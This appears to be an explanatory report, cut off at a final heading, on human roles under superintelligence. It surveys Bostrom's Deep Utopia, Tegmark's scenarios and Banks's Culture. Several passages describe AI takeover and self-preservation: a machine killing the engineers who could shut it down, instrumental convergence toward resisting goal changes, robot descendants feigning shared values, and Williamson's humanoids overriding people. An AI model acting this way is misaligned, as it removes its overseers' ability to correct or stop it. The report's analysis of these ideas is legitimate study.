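# What Role Humans Would Have Under a Benevolent, Indifferent or Hostile Superintelligence

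## The three cases and what a human role could mean

A superintelligence is a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking, including science, mathematics, planning, persuasion and predicting what people will do. Writers mostly use the word for future artificial intelligence (AI). In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) describe cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention. What people would do in such a world may depend on whether the machines' goals are benevolent, indifferent or hostile towards humans.

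A benevolent superintelligence wants what is good for people as an end in itself. An indifferent one, which some writers call "disinterested", has goals that give people no weight either way. A hostile (or malevolent) one wants people to be harmed or subjugated, or deliberately harms them as a means to something else.

Whether a superintelligence is indifferent or hostile depends on its conduct as well as its goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it covers farmland with computers and people starve as a result, it is indifferent. If it first kills the engineers who could switch it off, it counts as hostile because it has deliberately harmed people as a means to its goal, even though that goal is the same and it has no ill will toward anyone.

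Real motives could also be mixed. A system could care a little about people and a great deal about something else, or care about some people and not others. Several superintelligences with different goals could share one world. A machine's goals can also differ only trivially from what its makers wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines a machine that values people's drinking green tea slightly too much.

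The mathematician Alan Turing raised this worry in 1951, in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). If machines came to think more intelligently than people, he asked, "then where should we be?" He added that people might keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled.

The best-known statement came from the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The sentence goes on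 to require that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good therefore expected the machine both to save humanity and to make human inventors unnecessary.

### Five things a role can mean

A human "role" could mean any of five things. The first is survival. The second is living well, with health, comfort and enjoyment. The third is a needed role, meaning activity whose result someone wants and would not get as well, or with as few resources, without the human. The fourth is self-direction, meaning that a person's own choices make a real difference to how their life goes. The fifth is the final say, meaning the power of humans, singly or together, to decide what the superintelligence does and to stop it.

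Take one Tuesday in the life of Ruth, a former bus driver, and run it five ways.

In one version, a machine keeps Ruth in a locked room as a specimen. She is alive, but she is in pain and nothing she decides changes anything.

In another, Ruth wakes without the backache she got from twenty years of driving, eats a breakfast she loves and spends the afternoon listening to music. The machine chose all of this, and when she asks for something different, it persuades her to change her mind before lunch. She is living well, but nobody needs anything she does and her choices make no difference.

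Alternatively, robots might still be scarce, so the machine needs human workers. Ruth hauls cable for fourteen hours, hungry and under orders. The work would go more slowly without her, so her role is needed even though her life is miserable.

An indifferent superintelligence might have no interest in the valley where Ruth lives alone. She has self-direction, since her choice to plant beans or potatoes determines whether she eats in winter. But she has a rotting tooth, nobody else wants her beans, and she could do nothing if the superintelligence took an interest in the valley.

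In the last version, humanity votes every evening on what the machine may do, and a majority can shut it down. The majority has approved a scheme that assigns Ruth a dormitory bed, little food and no occupation. Humans collectively have the final say, but Ruth has only one vote among billions.

A person must be alive to have any of the other four. Apart from that, people can usually lose one and keep others, so arguments about the future go wrong when they infer the loss of all from the loss of one. Ruth's comfortable Tuesday shows two losses that philosophers have named. If everyone lives as she does, the world is in what Nick Bostrom calls deep redundancy, where human effort is unnecessary for any practical purpose. She also lives under what Philip Pettit calls domination, because the machine has the power to interfere with her at will, even if it never does.

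### Why so much rests on what the machine wants

Behind much of the writing on this subject lies an argument that its users seldom set out in full. A reconstruction:

1. A weaker party keeps a place beside a much stronger one only if the stronger party needs it, or the weaker party has the power to insist, or the stronger party wants it to have a place.
2. A superintelligence would not need humans, because it could do whatever they do better and more cheaply.
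3. Humans would not have the power to insist, because they could neither overrule the superintelligence nor stop it.
4. So humans would keep a place only if the superintelligence wanted them to have one.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines people and machines living side by side under property rights, then asks why the machines should respect those rights when they "don't need humans for anything". He later says that AIs that leave people in peace do so because they want to or because someone forces them to. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a lay introduction, uses lions to illustrate the power that intelligence gives. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, but people keep them in zoos, hunt them for sport and hold them close to extinction because of a single advantage, intelligence.

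The argument is only as good as four assumptions about the machine.

The superintelligence must be better than humans at every task. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn refer to "almost all" human labour and note an exception, which is that customers might want work done by a human, as some now prefer handmade goods. They assume this scenario as a starting point and do not argue that it is likely. The exception is real, but the customers are other people, so it would give humans work to do for one another without giving the machine any reason to keep them.

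An AI will replace human workers only if its work is cheap. Tegmark supposes that the first AI of human ability costs a million dollars for each hour of human-level work. Employers would then keep hiring people, even to improve the AI. Humans would lose that job only when the AI's cost fell far below their pay. Even then, people may have something to sell because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.

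The three cases assume that nobody can overrule the superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. According to Tegmark, one system could end up in charge if AI went from below human ability to far above it in days, but competitors would have time to catch up if the change took decades. Even a ruling system might struggle to govern its own parts, because a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, which to a small, fast AI would be like four months to a person. Rival superintelligences could check one another, but it is less clear whether that would help people, since ten of them might need humans no more than one would.

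Its goals must also be stable, since otherwise its kindness today is little evidence of how it will act next century. Bostrom gives a reason to expect stability. If an agent's goals change, it will probably not achieve its current ones, so it has grounds to resist the change. Stable goals would also keep an indifferent machine indifferent. But an agent might rewrite its goals to make itself trustworthy to partners who can inspect them, or because it already wanted to become more compassionate. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to value it in a way they do not yet.

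Even if all four are granted, the first step has a gap. Many beetles survive alongside humanity although nobody needs them, nobody cares about them, and they have no power to insist on their place. They survive because they live where people have no reason to build. Humans might survive through neglect in the same way.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Two claims about machine goals are relevant here, one about whether intelligence would bring goodwill and the other about whether an indifferent superintelligence would be safe for humans.

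According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Tegmark illustrates this with losing chess, in which each player tries to lose. The programs that compete at it are about as smart as ordinary chess programs but have the opposite aim. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can therefore accept the thesis, because a machine might plan superbly but lack what it needs to grasp moral truth or be moved by it.

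The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. It allows for a superintelligence that values human welfare, but Bostrom thinks building one would take deliberate effort, and that a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi is probably easier to make.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The pi machine, for example, has a reason to stay on because it can't calculate decimals when switched off. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would calculate fewer decimals if someone changed it. Since pi has infinitely many decimals, the machine can always use more matter and energy to build more computers. Its goal doesn't mention people, but people might interfere, and they and the ground they live on are made of matter it could use.

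This answers the objection that a machine might simply neglect people. Beetles are safe in a forest that nobody wants, but a machine with an unlimited use for matter would have a use for every forest. Bostrom also uses the example to warn that the machine might treat people well while cooperation produced the most decimals, and turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more without them.

Thorstad objects that this conflates claims of very different strength. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, that does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with several values might hold back for similar reasons.

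Thorstad adds that language models already show good moral understanding, which makes them less likely to take a crude instruction literally. To illustrate this, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

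The bank example works because the person who declines to rob the bank gives other people some weight, which an indifferent superintelligence by definition does not. So the objection bears mainly on how likely a superintelligence is to be indifferent, and has little bearing on what an indifferent one would do. GPT-4o's reply is weak evidence about that likelihood. It shows that the model can identify what people consider right, but a machine could do that and still pursue other goals.

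Thorstad's point about degree is harder to dismiss, because many agents want some power but very few want all of it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses formal decision theory and finds at least some truth in instrumental convergence. The claim may predict little, though, because an observer who does not know an agent's goals often cannot rank the agent's options by how much power they bring. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence that nobody can overrule is such an agent, so convergence is a better guide to the extreme case in the four-step argument than to the weaker systems that would come before it.

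### Who keeps what in Tegmark's scenarios

*Life 3.0* lists twelve "aftermath" scenarios, which Tegmark chose to span the range of possibilities. Four of them contain no superintelligence: people abolish property and live on a guaranteed income, a surveillance state bans the research, humanity goes back to pre-technological life, or it destroys itself first. The remaining eight appear below. Sorting them by the five kinds of role is this report's interpretation, not Tegmark's.

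| Scenario | Staying alive | Living well | Needed role | Self-direction | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | While the machines respect property | Varies widely | Little; the machines want only human land | Yes, for those with property | No |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes, materially | No | A choice among prepared ways of life | No |
| Gatekeeper | Up to people | Up to people | Yes | Yes | No, though people run almost everything else |
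| Protector god | Yes | Mostly | Yes, because the AI holds back | Mostly | No |
| Enslaved god | Up to the controllers | Up to the controllers | Some, in understanding and building what the AI invents | Up to the controllers | Yes, for the controllers |
| Conquerors | No | No | No | No | No |
| Descendants | Until the last generation dies | Yes | No | Some | No |
| Zookeeper | Some people | Basic needs only | No | Little | No |

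Humans keep the final say in one row, the enslaved god, where it belongs to whoever controls the machine. This is the scenario that denies step 3, because people confine the machine and use what it invents. Tegmark thinks the result could be anything from a world without disease or poverty to brutal repression. Cautious controllers would use only technology they could understand and build themselves, which would preserve some human work but slow progress. The machine might also escape.

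Tegmark uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs to distinguish the protector god, the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper, which all hold unchallenged power. The zookeeper meets the most basic needs, providing food, safety and enough stimulation to keep the humans interesting to watch. The dictator adds education and fun. It divides the Earth into sectors for pursuits such as knowledge, art, religion and gaming, and lets people move between them. Many residents still find their lives pointless, because the AI has already made every discovery they could make. The protector god cares most about meaning. It steers events through small interventions that look like luck, and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. To stay hidden, it lets some preventable suffering happen. People's lives differ across these three worlds only because the machines' goals differ,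 as the four-step argument would predict.

The gatekeeper is harder to classify. Its goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It does not otherwise care what people do, and would not intervene if they caused great suffering or went extinct. Yet it leaves them far more to do than the benevolent dictator does, so a superintelligence's benevolence does not determine how much room it leaves for human action. But someone would have had to build the gatekeeper's restraint into its goal deliberately, and the pi machine has no such restraint.

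The conquerors and descendants scenarios both end with no humans. In the descendants scenario, the gentler of the two, each person receives a robotic child who learns from them, adopts their values and makes them proud, while humanity dwindles under a one-child policy. Tegmark points out that the two scenarios barely differ over the billions of years that follow, except in how the last human generations fare and what they believe will happen next. The parents could not know whether their robotic children were only pretending to share their values until the humans were gone.

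Good intentions can also lead to the zoo. In this scenario, designers build a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It does so by confining them to a happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and it uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

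## The view that no human effort would be needed even if all goes well

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would have left to do if they developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and shared out what it produced. Unlike the designers of Tegmark's happiness factory, they would have asked a friendly machine for the right thing. Bostrom thinks almost no human effort would be needed for practical purposes, because a machine could deliver nearly every useful result sooner, better and more cheaply. This would be as true of people's hobbies as of their jobs.

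Bostrom assumes that things will go well but doesn't predict it. His earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014), was about how they might go badly. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he named three problems that he sets aside in the new book: getting AIs to do what people want, stopping people from using obedient AIs to fight or oppress one another, and treating digital minds decently if they turn out to matter morally. He writes about what comes after these problems are solved because somebody will eventually have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and he would like them to have thought about it first.

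### A solved world

A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly every capability that the laws of nature allow. Bostrom's "solved world" has reached this point and has also resolved its main social conflicts. In his review of the book, the writer Calum Chace describes this world as enormously abundant, with no significant scientific problems left. Even there, some people will go without something they want. For example, two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht in the world.

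People in a solved world live in deep redundancy, which Bostrom also calls a post-instrumental condition. He separately claims that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity, so people could change their bodies, moods, abilities and desires more or less at will. He calls a world where people can do this "plastic".

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical necessity holds our lives together the way an exoskeleton holds together an insect's soft parts. Everyone who has ever lived has had things they needed to do, such as paying the rent or looking after their teeth, and these chores give a life its shape. He worries about what happens to people when that necessity is gone.

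### Jobs go first, then hobbies

Shallow redundancy is Bostrom's name for the loss of all paid work. Once machines do everything better and more cheaply, nobody will pay for human labour. A common reply is that there will always be jobs because people always want more, but wanting more doesn't give anyone a way to earn it. People have kept wanting more as they have grown richer. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people four to eight times richer would scarcely need to work. Bostrom guesses that they now work perhaps 25% less and have taken most of the gain as extra consumption, a lot of it spent on outdoing the neighbours, as when the owner of a 200-metre yacht wants a longer one because another billionaire has built one of 210 metres.

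A few jobs might remain because customers care who does them. According to Chace, Bostrom accepts that some customers may want a conscious being to do the work and that some work may require someone with moral status, though conscious machines could take those jobs too. Bostrom isn't certain that jobs would disappear at all. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that Bostrom also considers whether new desires, ambitious social projects or competition for status could keep people working indefinitely.

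If the jobs do disappear, Bostrom thinks people can cope. He calls this problem "relatively superficial" (quoted in the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of the book). Children and pensioners mostly have no jobs, and few people think their lives are worse for it. A society without work would need a leisure culture, which would raise people to enjoy art, sport, nature, games, food and conversation, as ours raises them to earn a living.

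Deep redundancy also threatens the leisure culture. People do many things in their free time partly for a result, and in a solved world they could have the result without the activity.

Exercise is the clearest case. The blogger Daniel S. Smith points out that Bill Gates doesn't have to work but still has to go to the gym. He can't pay someone to exercise for him. In Bostrom's world, tiny robots would condition his muscles while he slept. Ruth, the former bus driver, could still run along the river, and it would be as pleasant as ever. But on wet mornings she used to go only for the sake of her heart, and now she would be just as fit if she stayed in bed.

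Learning would not have to take effort either. Bostrom imagines an AI editing the brain to add knowledge and skills directly. Someone who wanted to speak Portuguese could study it for six years or wake up tomorrow speaking it. They might still take classes for enjoyment, but they would not need them to learn the language.

Shopping is partly a search, even though many people also enjoy it for itself. A system that could predict Ruth's taste better than she could would have found the coat she'd love before she went out. She could still spend a pleasant afternoon going round the shops, but she would come home with a worse coat. Gardening, decorating and collecting antiques raise the same difficulty. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, makes the general point that much of what people think they value for its own sake has a large practical component, and loses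 its appeal once their taking part no longer helps.

Bringing up children is the hardest example because the child bears the loss. If a robot could teach a child better than her parents and never lost its temper, anything the parents did themselves, which Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting", would leave her a little worse off than she could have been. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), takes this to mean that loving parents would step aside, and that insisting on doing the job would be selfish. He isn't sure that Bostrom is right, since much of care meets small needs, and the good that people get from looking after one another may outweigh doing it less well than a robot. According to Chace, Bostrom also argues that parenting would fill too little of a very long life to give the whole of it a purpose.

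Something similar could happen between friends. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, has a friend who still prefers talking to him about her problems but said she would already swap some other friends for an AI. Greenberg thinks it matters a lot whether the listener is conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop asking that question after a while, and that some artificial companions might be conscious anyway. He doesn't recommend replacing friends with machines, and admits the idea seems repellent at first. He wants to know whether that reaction would survive scrutiny or only reflects how his generation grew up.

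The exercise and learning examples are stronger than the parenting one. A person who exercises or studies wants to be fit or to know something, and the machine supplies that. But a child may want her father to read to her because he is her father, and a robot that reads better doesn't give her that. Bostrom's argument depends on people mainly wanting services from one another, which is doubtful for parents and friends.

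### What Bostrom thinks would remain

Bostrom notes that a solved world would end a huge amount of human and animal suffering, and that this alone might be reason enough to want it. He then adds the other things that would be good about it, one at a time.

Pleasure comes first, and he told Clearer Thinking that this trite subject may still be the most important one. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, argues that people shouldn't dismiss it too quickly. They liken "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's capacity for pleasure, to heroin because drugs are the nearest thing they know. With better technology, Alexander suggests, someone could walk through a wood at sunrise feeling both the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity.

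Besides pleasure, Bostrom includes what he calls experience texture, meaning what the pleasure is about. People could enjoy beauty, understanding truth or admiring goodness, and their improved minds would let them see far more of each. A reader might run out of new things to find in Shakespeare after some decades. But Bostrom thinks humbler pleasures keep their value, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier.

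To give people in this utopia more to do, Bostrom next adds artificial purpose, a goal that someone adopts in order to have the activity of pursuing it. The philosopher Bernard Suits had already worked out this idea for games. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole and drop it in, but that wouldn't count, because the goal includes the rule that the ball must get there by means of a golf club. People in a solved world could add the same kind of rule to any goal. Ruth could decide to learn Portuguese from books, with no brain editing, and then she would have to study. Climbers already follow such a rule when they refuse to take a helicopter up a mountain.

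The power to alter minds could make all of this feel as satisfying as anyone wished, but Bostrom doesn't think that would be enough. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his own brain so that he delights in carving perfect chair legs. Peer still isn't bored after carving hundreds of thousands of them, but the rewiring has only changed how he feels about his life, which is still extremely boring.

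### Purposes that only a person can fulfil

People could still have a real purpose if others wanted them to do something personally. This is Bostrom's answer, as he gave it to Clearer Thinking, to the objection that golf is not a real purpose because nobody needs the ball in the hole. If A wants B to get what B wants, and B wants A to do a certain thing personally, then A has to do it, because no machine can do it on A's behalf. For example, if Ben wants a cake that Ann has baked herself, even a better cake from a machine won't do, so Ann, who is fond of Ben, has a reason to bake one.

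Bostrom admits that the bare version is "a bit hokey". Alexander describes a more dramatic one, which he finds a little gimmicky. One person pledges to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, and has their own brain altered to ensure the misery if the pledge proves hard to keep. The friend must now climb Everest to save them. The first person agrees to this because giving someone a purpose is also a way of doing some good.

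Its worse defect is that a plastic world offers a much quicker cure for the misery than climbing a mountain, since whoever altered the brain can alter it back. The climb is therefore necessary only while the miserable person refuses treatment, and the climber might reasonably ask them to stop refusing. Ben's cake is a better example because his wish is ordinary and nobody installed it to keep Ann busy.

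Bostrom thinks ordinary cases like Ben's are common. Greenberg gives him the example of a wedding guest who lets the couple down by having an AI write their speech, even if the speech is very good. Similarly, if Ruth has promised to sit with her sister in the evening, she breaks the promise by sending a robot. Many traditions also require people to take part themselves, so a community that built robots to perform its rites would not have kept its traditions going. Alexander's examples are going to church at Easter and fasting on Yom Kippur. For people without a religion, he suggests honouring the dead. A hard-working grandmother may have wanted her descendants to remember her, which only they can do.

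Bostrom expects many more reasons of this kind to appear. He calls them quiet values, and they include keeping faith with ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. People hardly notice them now because pain, poverty and injustice outshine them, as the sun outshines the stars at noon. If those problems went away, it would make sense for people to care more about the quiet values. This is a hopeful guess, and by its nature hard to check. Lederman proposes another reason, the work of making oneself into a particular person, with one's own patience, humour and tastes. In a plastic world Ruth could quickly become more patient, but someone would still have to choose how patient she should be, and if a machine chose, the result would not be her own work.

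Making the cake, giving the speech and keeping the vigil are all needed roles in the strict sense, so deep redundancy would never be quite complete. As with handmade goods, the need comes from another person, living or dead, or from a god, and never from the machine. That matters less here than elsewhere, because Bostrom assumes that the machine serves people.

Alexander then asks whether anything stronger is available, such as a unique and interesting contribution that directly improves the lives of many living people. He thinks perhaps not, but adds that most people don't make such a contribution now.

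### Sport, faith and the places where utopia stops

Alexander doubts that even Bostrom's modest list would last. Weightlifting, for example, holds people's attention because nobody fully understands what makes a champion, so an unknown might turn out to have a gift, or a coach might find a better way to train. In a solved world, a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly what they would lift in two years. A handful of people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan perfectly, and one would lose by missing a session for their mother's funeral. Team games would stay unpredictable for longer, but forecasters might still put one side's chances at 78.6% and attribute the remaining doubt to gusts of wind. If people had robot bodies, the richest player would buy the best one. Officials could ban expensive bodies, but they would then have to define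 an unfair advantage when people had chosen every feature of every body.

This is a serious problem for championships, but less of one for artificial purpose in general. Most people who run a marathon know beforehand that they won't win and have a fair idea of their finishing time. A forecast removes suspense, which is much of what spectators come for, but the runner still has to make the effort of running 42 kilometres. People could also choose not to look at the forecast.

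Alexander's objection about religion is that a superintelligence might find out which faith, if any, is true. If none is, worshippers lose their reason to worship. If one is, they know exactly what each prayer achieves, and going to church becomes like filing a tax return. People who could remove their own sinfulness with a brain edit would also have little to confess. Much of this depends on the assumption, which Alexander makes for the sake of argument, that intelligence alone could settle the question. The objection also applies to only some of Bostrom's candidates. For example, the grandmother wanted her family to remember her, and no discovery about God would change that.

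Bostrom mentions, almost in passing, zones where the technology is absent, and this is the one idea in the book that Alexander welcomes without reservation. A climber who falls into a crevasse there can't call a machine for help, and dies. Alexander immediately sees the difficulty of deciding whether somebody should come if the climber lies there shouting that the whole thing was a mistake. People could agree on a safe word in advance, but then a purist would want a zone without one, and a government would have to decide whether to allow it.

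He also imagines farming villages where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow, like a harsher version of the Amish settlements in Pennsylvania, and places where people who regret learning the truth about God have the knowledge erased and their intelligence lowered so that they can't work it out again. Someone could live for a century as Napoleon with no memory of having been anyone else.

*Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (Cordasco and Véliz, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the farming villages would let people feel useful. It argues that holding back technology to protect jobs wouldn't preserve that feeling, because workers would know they had a role only because a policy protected it, and such a role can't support their self-esteem. A farmer in the zone would similarly know that there is food for everyone on the other side of the fence. Erasing the farmer's memory of the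 fence would remove the discomfort, but the farmer's pride would then rest on a false belief. The argument doesn't apply to the climber, because nobody climbs Everest in the belief that society needs them to. The zones therefore seem better suited to providing danger and difficulty than a sense of usefulness.

Alexander's other suggestion is politics, which he says Bostrom barely touches. People with no material worries would still disagree, for example about whether to permit zones without a safe word. A superintelligence could predict the effects of each option and could probably draft a better law than any parliament. But if people want to live under rules they have made themselves, the machine can't satisfy that wish by making the rules for them. This makes politics one of the better candidates for a lasting human activity, but only if people's decisions take effect. If the machine quietly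 overrules their bad choices, they may be playing one more game without knowing it.

Alexander's last complaint is that Bostrom never tells a story set in this world, although the book contains several other stories. Alexander isn't sure he could write one himself in which the characters' lives looked both happy and meaningful from the outside. His difficulty suggests that a list of surviving goods falls well short of describing how someone would spend an ordinary day, though it doesn't prove that no good life is possible there.

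### Does what remains make up for what goes?

Hammerton finds two gaps in Bostrom's optimism. One is in his suggestion that lives rich in beauty and pleasure might make up for a shortage of meaning. Bostrom doesn't say how much beauty and pleasure would make up for how much missing meaning, so he gives readers who think no amount of bliss can compensate for uselessness no reason to change their minds.

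The second concerns meaning. On a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good and produce something of value as a result. People in deep utopia produce nothing that wouldn't have existed without them, so their lives fall short by this standard. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which they could do better than anyone can today, and he develops his own theory on which it is enough. Hammerton accepts that this theory is plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. The book therefore shows only that lives in deep utopia can be highly meaningful if a theory like Bostrom's is right. In the last lecture, a dean cuts off the fictional Bostrom before he can reveal the meaning of life, and Hammerton regrets that the book has no proper conclusion.

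Several philosophers have since argued that the losses would be larger than Bostrom thinks. In *All Play and No Work?*, O'Brien (2025) discusses work that is valuable in itself, such as science, philosophy and art. O'Brien argues that if AI does this work more efficiently, people will have less incentive to do it and may lose the skill. Even for those who continue, the work will lose meaning and value simply because the machines exist. O'Brien rejects games as a substitute and concludes that there is some reason to slow AI development. Agatonović (2025) criticizes Bostrom more directly, arguing that he overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning of human life.

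Lederman sees the appeal of this view but disagrees with it. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think his life any worse, because what mattered was the lives he saved. This is a good argument against caring about being first, but it doesn't show that scientists would still have valuable work to do after a superintelligence had found every cure. The aliens had not shared their penicillin with anyone on Earth, whereas the superintelligence would have shared its cures, so a human who rediscovered one would save nobody. Lederman accepts that this kind of service is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss, but he denies that it would be a loss overall. It would be odd to regret the end of disease because doctors would have nothing left to cure. He suspects that philosophers who mourn the end of such service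 have mistaken the values of their own profession for those of humanity.

He draws a comparison with the dying dialects of Val Camonica, an Italian valley whose villages had separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and several kinds of chestnut porridge. People there are right to grieve for the dialects. But the young don't wish that more people had to stay and speak them, and the old, who remember when they couldn't be sure of a meal, don't want to go back.

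Scripter explains why being better off overall may not console the people who live through the change. What gives a person's life meaning depends on the projects and identity they have built up over decades, so having many other worthwhile activities may not replace what they have lost. He is writing about the years when machines are taking jobs but a mature society without work is still far off. His argument has considerable force for people who would live through those decades, but less against Bostrom's finished utopia, where nobody would have grown up expecting to be useful.

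### What the conclusion depends on

Clever machines alone would not produce deep redundancy. Suppose superintelligence took over every job, but nobody found a way to build muscle without exertion or put a language straight into a brain. Everyone would then be roughly where Gates is now, able to have anything done for them except what has to happen in their own bodies and minds. Ruth would still need to run for the sake of her heart, and she would still have to study to learn Portuguese, even with the best teacher in history. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on technological maturity, and in particular on the power to alter people directly. That power also causes most of the problems for his remedies, since it offers a way to bypass the friend's misery, the athlete's training and the sinner's repentance.

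Chace doubts that a solved world will ever arrive. In the past, each solved problem revealed several more, and he expects this to continue. He prefers Kevin Kelly's idea of a "protopia", a world that is already very good and gets slightly better every day. But unsolved problems give people something to do only if people can help solve them, and they might not be able to. In Alexander's example, the remaining science might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter to read the results.

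Some open problems would leave people more to do than others. If bodies still need exercise, people will have a daily task that nobody else can do for them. Conflicts between people, by contrast, could be settled by someone else. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* complains that Bostrom raises the danger that population will grow until everyone is poor again, but doesn't resolve it. Better machines could postpone that outcome, but if the population keeps growing, somebody has to decide how many children people may have. A superintelligence could make that decision. Whether humans had a part in it would depend on who held the authority, and hardly at all on who was more intelligent.

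In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the assumptions that Bostrom set aside at the start. He thinks it quite unlikely that people like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of a solved world for long. He also doubts that its inhabitants would share the tastes of a present-day Western academic, and notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having vast numbers of descendants. Davis goes further and expects that anyone able to change themselves completely would want to, and would soon stop being human. People would have more urgent worries than how to fill their days if Hanson is right about control. If he and Davis are right about values, the inhabitants of a solved world might not feel the lack of purpose that troubles Bostrom's readers.

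A solved world also requires that someone actually solve everything. A benevolent superintelligence might be able to cure, build and discover whatever people asked for but still decide to leave some of that work to them, which is close to what Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed.

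## The view that a benevolent superintelligence would leave people room to act

Some writers think a superintelligence that cared about people would choose to do less for them than it could, because people want to run their own lives as well as live comfortably. The usual examples come from science fiction. Jack Williamson wrote about machines that leave people nothing to do, and Iain M. Banks about machines that leave people free but don't need them.

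### The humanoids and the Culture

Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), is about Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town. A rival firm arrives with black machines called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer every home a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in return for permanent service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. Underhill would rather run his own business and support his own family. A humanoid tells him sweetly that this is impossible, since people no longer need to care for themselves.

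The humanoids do exactly what they promised. When Underhill drives through a red light, one of them explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that humanoids will soon drive every car. By the end they forbid anything that might injure anyone, and they operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor, who has spent decades trying to undo his mistake, comes out of surgery happy and no longer remembers making it. Underhill sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling behind the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch. His mother was so frightened for him that she kept him in his crib too long, and he couldn't hate the people overprotecting him because he loved them.

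Banks's Culture is far more attractive. Its thirty trillion citizens, human and machine, want for nothing, and the humans live in good health for 350 to 400 years. Vastly superhuman AIs called Minds run the ships and the larger habitats. But *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, names one desire the Culture can't satisfy from its own resources, "the urge not to feel useless". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about what is wrong with the Culture.

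Banks (1994) had already taken up the problem in *A Few Notes on the Culture*. He writes that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless, and that a stable civilisation has to find a balance. The Culture's factories run themselves, and human labour has become something like a hobby. Where production needs intelligent supervision, the Culture can provide as much of that work as its members want. Its Contact branch studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes intervenes in them. Most citizens have nothing to do with Contact, but its good works let them feel "vicariously useful".

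His better defence is that people in the Culture are free. Nothing is compulsory, and the Culture has manners instead of laws. Anyone can call a referendum on anything, and every citizen has one vote. Before the largest war in the novels, the ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and the minority broke away and stayed neutral. People who dislike the Culture can also leave, but they lose its technology.

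The Culture's humans therefore direct much of their own lives, but they are needed for almost nothing. Banks describes the humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and says that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The adjustable supervision jobs have the weakness that Cordasco and Véliz find in protected jobs generally, because the people doing them would know that the jobs existed for their benefit. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture as a liberal utopia that may contain the seeds of its own critique.

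### Too many lions

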